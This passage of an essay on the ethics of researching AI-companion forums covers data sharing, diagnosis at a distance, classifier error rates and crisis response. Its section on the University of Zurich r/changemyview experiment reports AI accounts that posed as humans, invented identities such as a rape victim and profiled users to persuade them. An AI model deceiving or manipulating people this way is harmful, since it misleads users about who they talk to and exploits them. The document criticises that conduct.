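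Pataranutaporn and colleagues do not mention sharing data in their ethics statement, and MIT's page for the paper lists no data set, though they may have released one elsewhere. Keeping the posts private protects members but prevents outsiders from checking how the classifiers labeled net benefit or harm. The team could share the labels and invented posts that show how it applied each category.

Practice elsewhere varies widely. *LLM-Based Synthetic Dataset for Mental Health Text Analysis* (2026) contains, according to its publishers, 5,184 real posts from three mental health forums alongside versions rewritten by language models. Releasing only the rewritten versions might have protected the people who wrote the posts. By contrast, the *README document for Improving Peer Online Forums (iPOF) Datasets* states that the project's data on peer-support forums is for storage only and that nobody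 should share it. Controlled access is a middle option, but someone has to assess applications and enforce the agreements for as long as the data exists, which an independent investigator may not be able to do.

### The OkCupid release

In May 2016, a group led by Emil Kirkegaard, then a student at Aarhus University in Denmark, published data on nearly 70,000 users of the dating site OkCupid. They had copied the profiles with software, without asking the users or the company. The files contained usernames, ages, locations, sexual preferences and answers to thousands of personal questions, some of them about sex and drugs.

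When someone on Twitter asked whether the group had tried to anonymise the data, Kirkegaard replied, "No. Data is already public." That was doubtful, because OkCupid let people limit their profiles to logged-in users, and the group had collected the data through an account. More importantly, a person who answers questions to find a partner has not agreed to appear in a searchable table alongside other users. After the release, someone curious about a colleague could download the files and look for a username they knew from elsewhere, rather than having to join the site and come across her profile.

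The group had posted the data on the Open Science Framework. The site removed the files after OkCupid made a copyright complaint, and Aarhus University distanced itself from the project. By then other people had downloaded copies that nobody could take back.

Deleting the usernames might not have been enough to protect members' identities. Reagle describes an earlier data set of Facebook profiles from which researchers had removed students' names. Once readers worked out the students' university and year group, they could identify some of them, such as the only student from a particular country. A data set from one companion forum has the same weakness, because readers already know where its members post.

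### Storage, deletion dates and removal requests

Posts that a team never intends to release can still leak. Researchers should encrypt the text, limit who can open it, and store usernames separately from everything else. Reagle suggests a shared spreadsheet that lists each quotation with its source and its disguised version, which would prevent many of the mistakes in the 22 studies. If that spreadsheet leaked, it would reveal the source of every disguised quotation, so it needs the strictest protection and should be the first file the team deletes.

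The team should set deletion dates before it collects anything. It can usually delete posts the filter rejected after checking the filter, and usernames once it no longer needs them to remove duplicates or honour objections. It must keep the full text until the paper has passed review, and often longer, because many universities and journals require researchers to keep their data for some years. If so, the team can move the text to closed storage and name a person responsible for deleting it. Copies also end up in backups, email attachments and accounts with AI companies, so the deletion plan should list those places too.

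Members need a way to ask for their posts to be removed. The publication should give a contact address that will still work after a student graduates or a project ends. A member should not have to reveal her legal name to protect her pseudonym, so the team can verify her request by asking for a short message from the account that made the posts. Under the GDPR, researchers normally have to answer such a request within a month, although they can sometimes refuse to erase data if erasure would seriously impair the research.

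Removal requests need to be handled quickly because copies of a post multiply. Pushshift, once the main archive of Reddit posts, accepted removal requests, but Reagle reports that its backlog at one point exceeded a year. Another service used old copies of the archive that still contained posts Pushshift had since removed. A research team that has shared data under an agreement can ask every recipient to confirm that they have deleted a post, but a team that has published the text openly can only correct its own copy.

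When someone asks for a post to be removed, the team can delete its text and exclude it from any later analysis, but leave published totals as they are. Removing one post from a count of thousands barely changes the total, and recalculating published figures after every request could reveal what the person had written, since anyone could compare the old and new tables.

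## Describing distress without diagnosing people

Researchers can describe a post's author wrongly even if they disguise the post so well that nobody recognises her. The most damaging mistake is diagnosis at a distance, or attributing a mental disorder to someone they have not examined. This is easy to do on companion forums, where members write openly about despair, sleepless nights and beliefs that outsiders find strange.

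### What a diagnosis requires

A clinician needs more than a sad statement to diagnose depression. The DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, requires at least five of nine symptoms during the same two weeks, including low mood or a loss of interest or pleasure. The symptoms must cause significant distress or interfere with daily life, and the clinician must rule out other explanations, such as a drug or a physical illness. Clinicians therefore ask follow-up questions, use tested questionnaires and structured interviews, and sometimes consult medical records or relatives.

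A post is what someone chose to write for a particular audience at one moment. If a member writes that she can't go on without her companion, she may be suicidal, heartbroken or writing a scene for a role-play. A clinician would ask her which is true. Posts can also show no sign of an illness. *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media* (Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2019) describes a patient with schizophrenia whose posts were mostly about travel and hobbies.

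### The Goldwater rule

Psychiatrists in the United States have had a rule about diagnosing people from a distance for more than 50 years. In 1964, *Fact* magazine asked psychiatrists whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican presidential candidate, was fit for office. According to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, the magazine contacted 12,356 psychiatrists and 2,417 replied. Before publication, the medical director of the American Psychiatric Association warned the publisher that the answers were not valid without a thorough clinical examination. The magazine published them anyway. Healio's *APA reaffirms ethics of Goldwater Rule* (2017) reports that 1,189 respondents called Goldwater unfit, which was about half of those who replied and fewer than a tenth of those contacted. Goldwater sued for libel and won.

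The American Psychiatric Association adopted the Goldwater Rule in 1973 as Section 7.3 of its ethical principles. *Interpreting the Goldwater Rule* (Martin-Joy, 2017) gives the full wording. It covers anyone who is in the public eye or has "disclosed information about himself/herself through public media". Psychiatrists may share general expertise about mental health, but it is "unethical for a psychiatrist to offer a professional opinion" about such a person without having examined them and received permission to speak.

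In 2017, the American Psychiatric Association's president announced that its ethics committee had reaffirmed the Goldwater Rule (*APA Remains Committed to Supporting Goldwater Rule*). The rule binds only psychiatrists who belong to the association, so it doesn't apply to journalists, computer scientists or independent investigators. Psychologists have their own code.

The rule's wording seems to cover psychiatrists who read companion forums, because someone who posts about her illness on Reddit has arguably disclosed information through public media. But the ethics committee has usually interpreted the rule narrowly. In 1983 it approved of a psychiatrist who had testified about a defendant's competence from medical records alone. It explained that the rule was meant to protect public figures, and that being a defendant does not by itself make someone a public figure. It has also allowed psychiatrists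 to give insurance companies opinions on people they never met.

Martin-Joy argues that both a narrow and a broad reading of the rule cause problems. If it covers only comments to the media about public figures, little of its general principle remains. If it covers every opinion given without an examination, much routine work for courts and insurers becomes unethical. He wants a theory that explains why such opinions are acceptable inside institutions but not in the press. Part of the explanation may be that a defendant's lawyer can challenge a psychiatrist's evidence in court. A forum member described in a research paper usually has no comparable opportunity.

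### Whether the rule should cover researchers

Psychiatrists still disagree about the rule. Psychiatric News' *Session on Goldwater Rule Elicits Diverse Reactions From Participants* (2017) reports that Paul Appelbaum, a former president of the association, defended the rule as a valuable part of psychiatric ethics. Jerrold Post, known for profiling political leaders, called it "a masterpiece of contradictions" at the same session. Post has argued elsewhere that it conflicts with psychiatrists' duties to advise the government and educate the public. Kroll and Pouncey, in *The Ethics of APA's Goldwater Rule* (2016), object that it conflicts with the right to speak one's conscience about the stability of people in high office.

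These objections are much weaker when the subject is a forum member, and the case for protecting her is stronger than the case for protecting Goldwater. A woman who posts about her chatbot has no power over her readers, so they don't have the stake in her mental health that voters have in a president's. She also has fewer ways to defend herself than a senator does.

Readers may take a diagnostic label in a published paper as an expert finding whoever wrote it, and a label from software can seem even more objective. This is a reason to follow the rule even if, as researchers could argue, it exists partly to protect psychiatry's reputation and they aren't offering professional opinions. A more serious objection is that a ban on diagnosis might discourage people from reporting harm. In most cases it need not, because a researcher can still publish what the chatbot wrote, what the user wrote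 and what the user says happened next. A company or regulator needs those facts to judge the product, and a stranger's guess at a diagnosis adds little to them.

It is harder to decide whether the rule should extend to groups. Public health depends on claims about groups, and agencies estimate how common depression is without exposing anyone. They interview a sample of people with a tested questionnaire. Someone who calls a forum psychotic after reading its posts has neither sampled its members nor interviewed them, and has applied the label to all of them. Researchers should be free to publish rates of a disorder in a group if they measured the disorder in people, but they shouldn't estimate those rates from posts.

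One team trained models to screen Twitter users for autism, hoping to help communities with little access to diagnosis. The study's *Addendum* reports that the team deleted the data and the models because it had not obtained explicit consent and feared that insurers, colleges and governments could use such models to profile people. *Detecting Narcissistic Personality Disorder Traits on Forums* (2026) took a more permissive approach. It used Reddit posts under an ethics board exemption and reported only aggregate results, while acknowledging that the people who wrote the posts might not expect this use. Aggregate reporting protects those people, but someone could still use a finished model to label anyone whose posts they have. *Ethical Implications of the Use of Language Analysis Technologies* raises similar concerns about privacy and stigma, but also describes a use for these tools in early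 diagnosis and care.

### Four kinds of claim

Researchers can avoid most diagnoses at a distance by keeping four claims separate. The examples in the table are invented.

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed | Can a post supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person says they have a condition | A member wrote that she has bipolar disorder | Her statement | Yes, if the report attributes the claim to her |
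| A text contains a sign | The post expresses hopelessness | A written definition that different readers apply consistently | Yes |
| A person has a disorder | The member has depression | A clinical assessment, and her permission to publish it | No |
| The chatbot caused it | The chatbot made her depressed | An assessment, the order of events, and a comparison with what would have happened otherwise | No |

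People's statements about their own diagnoses are useful but not always accurate. Ernala and colleagues started with 635 Twitter users who had apparently reported a diagnosis of schizophrenia. Two psychiatrists read each statement with the posts around it, and the final data set contained only 153 people whose statements they judged genuine. A researcher can handle this uncertainty by writing that a member "says she has" a condition, since "claims to have" suggests that she is lying.

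Moore and colleagues distinguished a symptom from a disorder when they chose the term "AI delusions" for their study of 19 people's chat logs, rather than "AI psychosis", which newspapers had popularised. Psychosis is a broader condition in which delusions occur alongside hallucinations, disorganised thought and speech, and difficulty functioning. Chat logs can contain evidence of delusions without showing the rest. The researchers labelled 15.5% of users' messages as showing delusional thinking. They state that their labels describe these particular conversations and are not a test for finding delusional users elsewhere.

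"Delusion" is still a clinical word. The DSM defines delusions as fixed beliefs that don't change in light of conflicting evidence. A researcher can't tell from one message that a belief is fixed, and a chatbot that agrees with everything may never have given the user any conflicting evidence. Moore and colleagues had better grounds for using the word than a forum researcher would, because they had long records, a psychiatrist on the team, and participants who reported being psychologically harmed. Someone who has read only a few posts should describe the belief instead, for example by writing that a member believed her chatbot had chosen her for a mission.

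Lopez lists traits that apparently put people at risk from "parasitic" AI personalities, ranging from cannabis use to neurodivergence. Much of the list presumably came from what users had disclosed about themselves. Presenting these details as predictors may lead readers to assume that the traits make people susceptible, although Lopez had no comparison group to test this. The list can also hurt people who had no part in the study, such as an autistic employee whose manager reads it.

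### Attachment and addiction

Researchers studying companion users often describe strong attachment as addiction. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides chatbot addiction into escapist role-play, pseudosocial companionship and "epistemic rabbit holes", in which users keep pursuing information. Pataranutaporn and colleagues put emotional dependency and addiction into a single category, so it is unclear how many of the 9.5% of posts in that category described addiction.

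Agarwal and colleagues looked for signs of addiction using the psychologist Mark Griffiths's six-component framework. They renamed most of the components, and each can have a more ordinary explanation than addiction.

| Griffiths's component | Label in the study | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Salience: the activity dominates a person's thoughts and behaviour | Temperament modification | She has recently fallen in love |
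| Mood modification: the person uses it to change how they feel | Mood modification | She seeks comfort, as people do from friends |
| Tolerance: the person needs more of it for the same effect | Attachment to chatbot | She is fond of the companion but uses it no more than before |
| Withdrawal: the person feels bad without it | Anxiety after quitting chatbot | She is grieving because the company removed it |
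| Conflict: it damages relationships or other activities | Life disruption | Her family disapproves of the relationship |
| Relapse: attempts to stop fail | Inability to quit chatbot | She decided that stopping was a mistake |

The most important change Agarwal and colleagues make is replacing "tolerance" with "attachment". They define attachment as use that escalates over time, but a reader who sees only the label could conclude that affection is a sign of addiction. They associated AI romantic partners with mood modification (38%) and strong attachment (15%), and AI coaches with disruption to users' lives (25%). The result for coaches is more worrying because it concerns damage to relationships and personal goals, whereas someone who feels better after a conversation may have no problem. The researchers do not present these signs as diagnoses, but their title refers to "behavioral addiction",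 and many readers will see only the title.

*Addicted, attached, or just delegating* (2026), a review of research on problematic AI use, points out that there is currently no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots. Some of the studies it covers apply the DSM's criteria for behavioural addictions to AI, while others adapt definitions from research on gaming or social media. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (2026), a review of how people respond when a companion changes or disappears, similarly finds that the evidence does not establish emotional dependency on companions as a clinical disorder.

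The questionnaires have problems too. *People are not becoming “AIholic”* (2025) counts at least four scales for ChatGPT addiction, all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders, and warns against treating everyday behaviour as an illness. According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026), some scales may confuse emotional dependence with functional dependence. A programmer who can't work efficiently without a chatbot and a widow who can't bear an evening without one could get similar scores for different reasons.

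Compulsive chatbot use may still be real and harmful. The World Health Organization recognised gaming disorder only after years of argument, and official categories may eventually include compulsive chatbot use. Some users call themselves addicted, and researchers shouldn't correct them. But in their own descriptions, researchers should report behaviour, such as how long someone says she spends with the chatbot, how often she has tried to stop and what she has given up. Those details would remain useful whether or not experts recognise a disorder.

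### How well software detects distress

Even a carefully worded claim about signs in a text depends on how well researchers can detect them. Pataranutaporn and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to classify posts from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, then repeated the task with OpenAI's GPT-5-nano. When a post could have only one label, the two models' answers had an average correlation of 0.516, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. When a post could have several labels, the average overlap was 0.506. For example, if the models used four different labels between them for a post and agreed on two, the overlap would be 0.5.

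The researchers call this moderate agreement, which is fair, but the averages don't show how well the models agreed about each kind of harm. Agreement also doesn't establish accuracy, because two models can make the same mistake. The study's "objective risk assessment", which rated 1.9% of posts as medium-high risk, was a language model's judgment of the text. Another category, "reality dissociation", sounds like a clinical symptom but includes posts by people who had created elaborate fantasies.

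Moore and colleagues compared their model with human researchers on a sample of 560 messages. On a scale that corrects for chance, the model's agreement with the researchers was 0.566, and the researchers' agreement with one another was 0.613. The model therefore agreed with the researchers nearly as much as they agreed with one another. The score of 0.613 also shows that the researchers often disagreed about how to apply definitions they had helped write.

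A harder test is whether labels taken from social media match clinicians' diagnoses. Ernala and colleagues trained three models to detect schizophrenia from people's posts, using different substitutes for a diagnosis. For the first, they counted everyone who followed a schizophrenia charity on Twitter as a patient. For the second, they used people who said they had been diagnosed, and for the third, only those whose statements psychiatrists had judged genuine. They trained a fourth model on patients with a clinical diagnosis, then tested all four on 20 other patients and 9 healthy people. Each score is how often a model would rate a random patient as more likely to be ill than a random healthy person, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

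| What the model learned from | Score on similar data | Score on clinically assessed people |
|---|---|---|
| Followers of a charity | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| People who reported a diagnosis | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Reports that psychiatrists judged genuine | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Diagnosed patients | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The model that scored best on data like its training data did worst on real patients. It identified only 2 of the 20 patients and labelled 5 of the 9 healthy people as ill. It relied on words such as "mental", "health" and "illness", which the charity workers, carers and clinicians who follow a charity's account also use often. It could therefore mistake a healthy person who joked about being mentally ill for a patient.

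The test included only 29 people, so the exact scores are unreliable. The comparison was also somewhat unfair, because the first three models were trained on Twitter posts, while 99% of the posts by patients and healthy participants came from Facebook. This difference may explain part of the drop. But researchers who apply a model to a companion forum are also using it in a new setting, and they usually have no diagnosed patients to test it on.

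Other research supports caution about judging individuals. *Machine learning of language use on Twitter reveals weak and non-specific predictions* found that posts have low predictive power for any one person's mental health. It also notes that many well-established risk factors predict little individually, and that weak signals can still help researchers study large groups. Brookings' *How to responsibly predict depression diagnoses using social media* is more optimistic, saying that prediction models can now match the accuracy of traditional screening surveys. Its author works on such models and describes collecting data through a Facebook app in an urban hospital system. Even if that is right, a screening survey only identifies people who should have a proper assessment, which a forum researcher can't provide.

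### Rare signs and false alarms

A model that classifies most posts correctly can still be wrong about most of the posts it flags. Suppose that 1.7% of the 1,506 posts in the r/MyBoyfriendIsAI study, or about 26, really expressed suicidal thoughts. A model with 80% sensitivity (it catches 80% of these posts) and 95% specificity (it correctly clears 95% of the others) would catch about 21 of the 26, but it would also wrongly flag about 74 of the remaining 1,480. Nearly four in five of its flags would be false, because posts without suicidal thoughts are so much more common.

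The 1.7% figure is what the study's own model reported, so its specificity must have been better than 95%, or it would have flagged more posts. But nobody knows by how much. If researchers have measured a model's error rates, they can estimate the true share of posts with this formula:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If 1.7% of posts are flagged, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, the true share would be about 0.9%. About 15 of the 26 flags would be wrong. A small change in specificity can therefore cut the estimate in half.

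With so few flagged posts, the simplest solution is to read them all, as Moore and colleagues did for messages about suicide and violence. For these categories, they also required a model score of at least 9 out of 10 instead of the usual 7. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real cases, so researchers should also read a random sample of unflagged posts.

The share of posts about distress can differ from the share of users in distress, even if every post is labeled correctly. In a forum with 100 members, 10 might be in distress. If each of those 10 writes six posts about it and each of the other 90 writes one cheerful post, distress appears in 60 of 150 posts, or 40%. If members vote mainly for cheerful posts, the 50 top-ranked posts might include only 10 about distress, or 20%. A report could accurately give any of these three figures, but only the 10% is the share of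 members in distress.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues write that 4.6% "experience reality dissociation", but the figure is a share of top-ranked posts, not of people. Agarwal and colleagues' sample is also biased toward popular posts, because they included posts from r/CharacterAI only if their popularity score was above 25. In their study of companion disruptions, Do and colleagues used more careful terms. They reported changes in "suicidal expression" across whole communities, which describes the writing and does not imply a count of suicidal people.

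### The Aalto study of Replika users

Claims about cause need the most evidence. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a team led by Aalto University in Finland, made an ambitious attempt to provide it for AI companions by examining whether people's writing on Reddit changed after they took up Replika. They identified 3,451 people on r/replika who used phrases such as "my Replika". They treated each person's first post or comment on a Replika forum as the starting date, then collected everything the person wrote on Reddit in the year before and the year after. According to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, the analysis covered nearly 2,000 active users.

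The researchers compared these people with users of general chatbots such as ChatGPT, users of voice assistants, and Reddit users who had not posted about AI assistants at all. They matched people who had been similar beforehand in how much they posted, the words they used and how often they expressed distress. They then compared the changes over time:

estimated effect = (Replika users after − before) − (comparison users after − before)

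For example, suppose the share of posts with signs of loneliness rose from 4% to 7% among Replika users and from 4% to 5% among comparison users. The estimated effect would be two percentage points. In the actual study, Replika users' posts showed larger increases in language associated with loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. The posts also expressed more grief and focused more on relationships, which the researchers regard as a mixed result.

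This design is much stronger than counting sad posts on a companion forum. The comparison with users of other chatbots helps separate the effects of companions from those of chatbots in general. But matching can only account for what people's earlier posts revealed. Many of the 18 companion users the researchers interviewed said they had turned to an AI companion during a period of loneliness, grief or relationship breakdown. Someone whose marriage ended in March might start using Replika in April and write about loneliness all summer. If her earlier posts gave no hint of trouble, the researchers would match her with someone whose marriage had survived and attribute her distress to Replika.

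It is also uncertain when people started using Replika, because they may use it for months before they post about it. Some may have first posted to complain when the company removed erotic role-play in early 2023. Their later distress could then reflect losing a companion rather than having one. Joining a Replika forum might also change what people write about without changing how they feel, since loneliness is a normal topic there.

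The researchers measured distress with models trained on forums such as r/depression and r/SuicideWatch. These models were about 90% accurate on held-out data and had performed well in earlier studies. However, Ernala and colleagues' charity model also did very well on data like the data it was trained on. The Aalto models may have learned how people write on those forums, which isn't quite the same as how depressed people write.

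The university's article says that use of the companion "coincided with" more signs of distress, but it also calls the work one of the first causal studies of its kind. "Coincided with" is the safer description. The article also reports that the findings give no definitive answer on whether emotional support from AI helps or harms people. The study is a good reason to follow companion users over time with clinical questionnaires, but it does not show that Replika makes people depressed.

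### Choosing the words

The weak versions in the table turn limited evidence into a diagnosis or hide what happened. The examples about individual members and the figures in the first row are invented.

| Weak | Better |
|---|---|
| The forum is full of people with AI psychosis. | In 12 of the 200 posts we read, members described a belief that a doctor or relative had called delusional. |
| 1.7% of users are suicidal. | A language model labelled 1.7% of 1,506 top-ranked posts as mentioning suicidal thoughts. |
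| She is addicted to her chatbot. | She wrote that she had tried to stop several times and was losing sleep. |
| Replika makes people depressed. | After people first posted about Replika, language associated with depression increased more in their posts than in those of similar users. Other events in their lives may explain the difference. |
| Autistic people and drug users fall for parasitic AI. | Some of the accounts mentioned autism or drug use. Without a comparison group, we can't tell whether either was unusually common. |
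| A member had a negative experience with a chatbot. | A member wrote that a chatbot encouraged her after she told it she wanted to die. |

The last row is included because researchers can also be too cautious. If they replace every disturbing detail with "negative experience", readers can't tell a boring conversation from a dangerous one. If a man's doctors diagnosed psychosis and he agrees to publication, the report should use that word and explain where the diagnosis came from. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatrists' case notes that found 38 patients whose notes suggested a chatbot may have played a harmful role. Because these patients were already in psychiatric care, their notes are a much better source for clinical claims than a forum.

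Titles, abstracts and press releases need the same care as the main text. If a headline calls community members addicts, a caveat later in the paper will not correct it, and those members are more likely to see the headline than the caveat.

### When a post suggests danger

Researchers should not diagnose members, but they may come across a post suggesting that its author is about to kill herself. They don't need a diagnosis to take it seriously. However, trying to help can also do harm, as the UK charity Samaritans discovered in 2014.

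In October 2014, the charity Samaritans launched Samaritans Radar, an app for Twitter users who wanted to know if someone they followed was struggling. It scanned tweets for phrases such as "hate myself" and emailed the subscriber when it found one. The app did not ask the people who wrote the tweets for consent or tell them they were being monitored. Critics, including many people with mental health problems, objected that it would make them afraid to speak openly, and that a stalker or bully could use the alerts to learn when someone was most vulnerable. Samaritans suspended the app after nine days and closed it permanently the following year.

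The charity had good intentions and long experience with suicidal people, but it sent sensitive warnings to people who might have no training or might wish the author harm. A researcher who ran a live classifier on a companion forum would risk repeating the mistake. With the error rates in the earlier example, about 74 of every 94 alerts would concern people who had expressed no suicidal thoughts. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prevention* (2019) warns that acting on such predictions can lead to unnecessary confinement, violent confrontations with police, and a higher risk of suicide. A person should read the post and the replies before anyone sends a message or calls the police.

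The age of the post largely determines what a researcher can do.

| Age of the post | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| Up to a few days | Read the whole thread at once. If the danger seems real, alert the moderators and report the post to Reddit. If the post describes an immediate danger and states where the person is, call the emergency services there. |
| A few weeks | Check whether the author has replied in the thread since. If there is still reason to worry, ask the moderators whether they know about it. |
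| Months or years | Normally do nothing, and do not quote the post. |

Moderators are often the best people to tell about a member who may be in danger, because they may know her and can respond without revealing that a stranger was studying her. Reddit also lets users report a post that suggests a risk of suicide, and then sends the poster information about crisis services. Some people have misused this feature to taunt others, so a member mourning her chatbot might take an unexpected message as mockery. Researchers should use the feature when they think someone may be in danger, not for every expression of grief.

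A private message from the researcher is a last resort, for instance if the post is recent, no moderator responds and nobody has replied to it. The message should be short, explain who is writing and give details of a crisis service. It should not ask research questions or invite the member to join the study. A clinician can help draft it before the project begins, and an ethics board should approve the plan, since contacting a member may change how the rules apply. The researcher should not promise continuing support she can't provide.

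Researchers should leave it to Reddit and the emergency services to identify a post's author and send help. AI tools that identify people from their posts sometimes misidentify them, and a mistake could send armed police to a stranger's house. Even a correct identification could reveal the author's AI relationship to whoever opens the door.

Whether a researcher is legally obliged to act depends on the country and the researcher's profession. A psychiatrist or social worker on the team may have duties that a computer scientist does not, and should check what they are before anyone collects data. The team should also decide who has the final say, who covers weekends, and how to record its actions without keeping the member's name. If it has contact details for people who donated their chat logs, it should follow the emergency plan they agreed to when they joined.

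Researchers who wait a month before collecting posts, so that people have time to delete what they regret, will see most crises too late to help. The added privacy usually justifies the delay. Other members and moderators read the forum every day, and a researcher who offered to watch for danger would be taking on a job that needs trained staff at all hours.

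## Dealing with moderators, members and public attention

Moderators, who are usually volunteers, often know best how to help a member in a crisis. They also have to cope when research draws attention to their forum. In two of the best-documented recent disputes on Reddit, researchers told moderators about their studies too late or not at all.

### Why communities object to research

People who learn about a study only afterwards have lost their chance to refuse, and they may also object to how the researchers describe them. Sarah Gilbert, who led the survey of Reddit users about consent, also moderates r/AskHistorians, which removes any answer that is not thorough. In the CITI Program podcast interview *Engaging with Online Communities*, she recalls a study that compared conversations on several history forums and called her forum's moderation authoritarian. The researchers had not considered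 why the rules were so strict. Gilbert thinks talking to the moderators would have made the study more accurate and more ethical.

Communities also often complain that they get nothing back from research. Gilbert also studied a Canadian health-care community on Twitter, where some members had joined medical studies of rare diseases in the hope of getting better. Some never heard from the researchers again and did not know whether they had received a placebo. Members of a companion forum may feel similarly used if a paper about their grief advances a researcher's career and they never see the results.

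Communities also resent outsiders who arrive to mock them after publicity, and researchers with ties to a company whose product members depend on.

### The experiment on r/changemyview

On r/changemyview, a forum with about 3.8 million subscribers, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users award a "delta" to anyone who changes their view. From November 2024 to March 2025, a team linked to the University of Zurich ran AI accounts there and passed them off as people. This was a deceptive intervention because the researchers misled users about who was talking to them while trying to change their beliefs.

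*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes the procedure. Language models wrote 16 possible replies to a post, another model picked the best in a tournament, and the account posted it after a random delay. For some replies, a model first guessed the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history. Other replies came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas.

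According to The Decoder, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 deltas, or about one for every 13 comments. Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) reports that the researchers found the AI three to six times as successful as humans at changing minds.

Many of the comments used made-up identities or experiences. The forum's moderators later listed examples in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), including accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed examined 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed an identity or personal experience. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes instructions that forbade lying about facts and real events but let the model make up a persona with past experiences. An invented assault is a lie about a real event, so the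 prohibition achieved little. The researchers also said they had checked every comment by hand to make sure it was harmless, which would mean that a person read and approved the comments about rape and trauma.

The experiment had been through an ethics review. In April 2024, a university ethics committee received a plan for four studies on whether AI could reduce political polarisation, one of which involved AI accounts on forums. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the committee called that study "exceptionally challenging". It advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. This advice was not legally binding.

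The researchers told nobody on the forum until the experiment was over, and they knowingly broke its rule against undisclosed AI. The moderators say the team also switched from the value-based arguments in the approved plan to personalised ones without consulting the university's review board. The researchers nevertheless told the moderators that the board had approved the study.

The researchers made that disclosure on 17 March 2025. Logan MacGregor, then a new moderator, told the podcast Community Signal that the researchers answered questions openly and shared their ethics documents. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to advise against publication, investigate the approval, apologise publicly and require researchers to get moderators' permission before interacting with users. They feared that publication would encourage others to experiment on the forum. They also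 argued that the experiment was unnecessary because OpenAI had studied AI persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's posts.

The ethics committee replied that it had issued the principal investigator a formal warning and would consult communities before future experiments. But it considered the risks minimal and the findings important, and said suppressing publication would be disproportionate. It also had no legal power to stop the researchers from publishing. On 26 April, the moderators told the forum what had happened.

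Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. The researchers then apologised, decided not to publish and said they had permanently stopped using the data.

The university later distanced itself from the experiment, telling Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that the researchers were therefore responsible (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*). It is unclear how this fits with the formal warning, though the lead researcher and the principal investigator may have been different people. The results of the university's internal investigation and of Reddit's legal demands do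 not appear to be public.

The material remained in use after the paper was withdrawn. Reddit allowed the moderators to release an archive of the AI comments, which Jaidka and Ahmed analysed. They considered their study exempt from ethics review because the comments were not written by humans and contained no information that identified anyone. But several comments in their paper appear to quote the person the AI was answering, so some users' words have entered a second study without their consent.

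### Whether the deception was necessary

The researchers had a serious reason for the experiment. Governments or companies could secretly use AI to persuade people on forums, and a laboratory study may not show how well that would work. Unlike most of the moderators, MacGregor thought the researchers meant well. He blamed a system in which nobody could stop them.

Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, told Horizons that before allowing research without consent, she would check that the risks were no greater than those of daily life, that no other method could answer the question, and that the knowledge was worth having. She said researchers should also tell participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. In her view, the trauma therapist persona probably ruled out treating the study as low-risk, but she admitted that she might not have foreseen it. She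 would have required the moderators' authorisation, as for research in a school.

A later experiment suggests that researchers can study covert persuasion with consent. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers told participants at the start that they might encounter persuasive information, and set up a system that alerted the team to unsafe conversations. People who agree to a study may react differently from people arguing on a forum, but that is a weak reason for deceiving people about rape and trauma.

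### Which objections apply to silent observation

Researchers who only read posts do not manipulate anyone, so members who say these researchers "experimented on" them are mistaken. Several objections to the Zurich experiment still apply to these researchers.

| Objection to the experiment | Does it apply to reading posts without notice? |
|---|---|
| Users did not know and could not refuse | Yes |
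| The accounts pretended to be people | No, unless the researcher joins under a false identity |
| The researchers tried to change users' beliefs | No |
| A model profiled users from their posting histories | Yes, if researchers follow accounts or infer personal traits |
| The study broke the forum's rules | Yes, if the forum has a rule about research |
| Invented personas misrepresented real groups | Partly, since a careless report can also misrepresent people |
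| Users could no longer trust that they were talking to humans | No, though they may become wary of unseen readers |
| Volunteers had to deal with the consequences | Yes, if the study attracts attention |

For the retracted study of r/schizophrenia, a UK-based team silently observed the forum and analysed posts about receiving a diagnosis. It published its paper in June 2024. The researchers had ethical approval, but they had not contacted the forum's moderators, who must approve all research under its rules. A moderator told Retraction Watch that speaking even semi-anonymously is hard for people who struggle with paranoia, which made the intrusion worse. The team retracted the paper that December, and the lead author apologised for the distress.

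Readers of the article disagreed about the retraction. One compared the study to research on letters to a newspaper. Another replied that this group had already refused to take part without approval, so researchers needed a stronger justification. A third asked what right a group has to decide for anonymous individuals. A forum's rule is good evidence of what members expect, although it doesn't mean that each member has refused. Researchers who ignore the rule should explain why.

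After the dispute, the moderators polled members and kept the rule. They also introduced a tag that members could display to opt out of research, but removed it because nobody used it. The lack of use does not show that members were happy for researchers to use their posts, because the approval rule already protected them and displaying the tag would have drawn attention to the people who most wanted to avoid it.

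Some forums have research policies, including r/AskHistorians and r/IndianCountry, a forum for Indigenous people. The description of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI reprinted in The Justice directs newcomers to the rules but does not mention research. Researchers should check a forum's current rules and ask the moderators, even if it has no research policy, because the lack of one does not mean research is allowed.

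### A Replika study that became an advertisement

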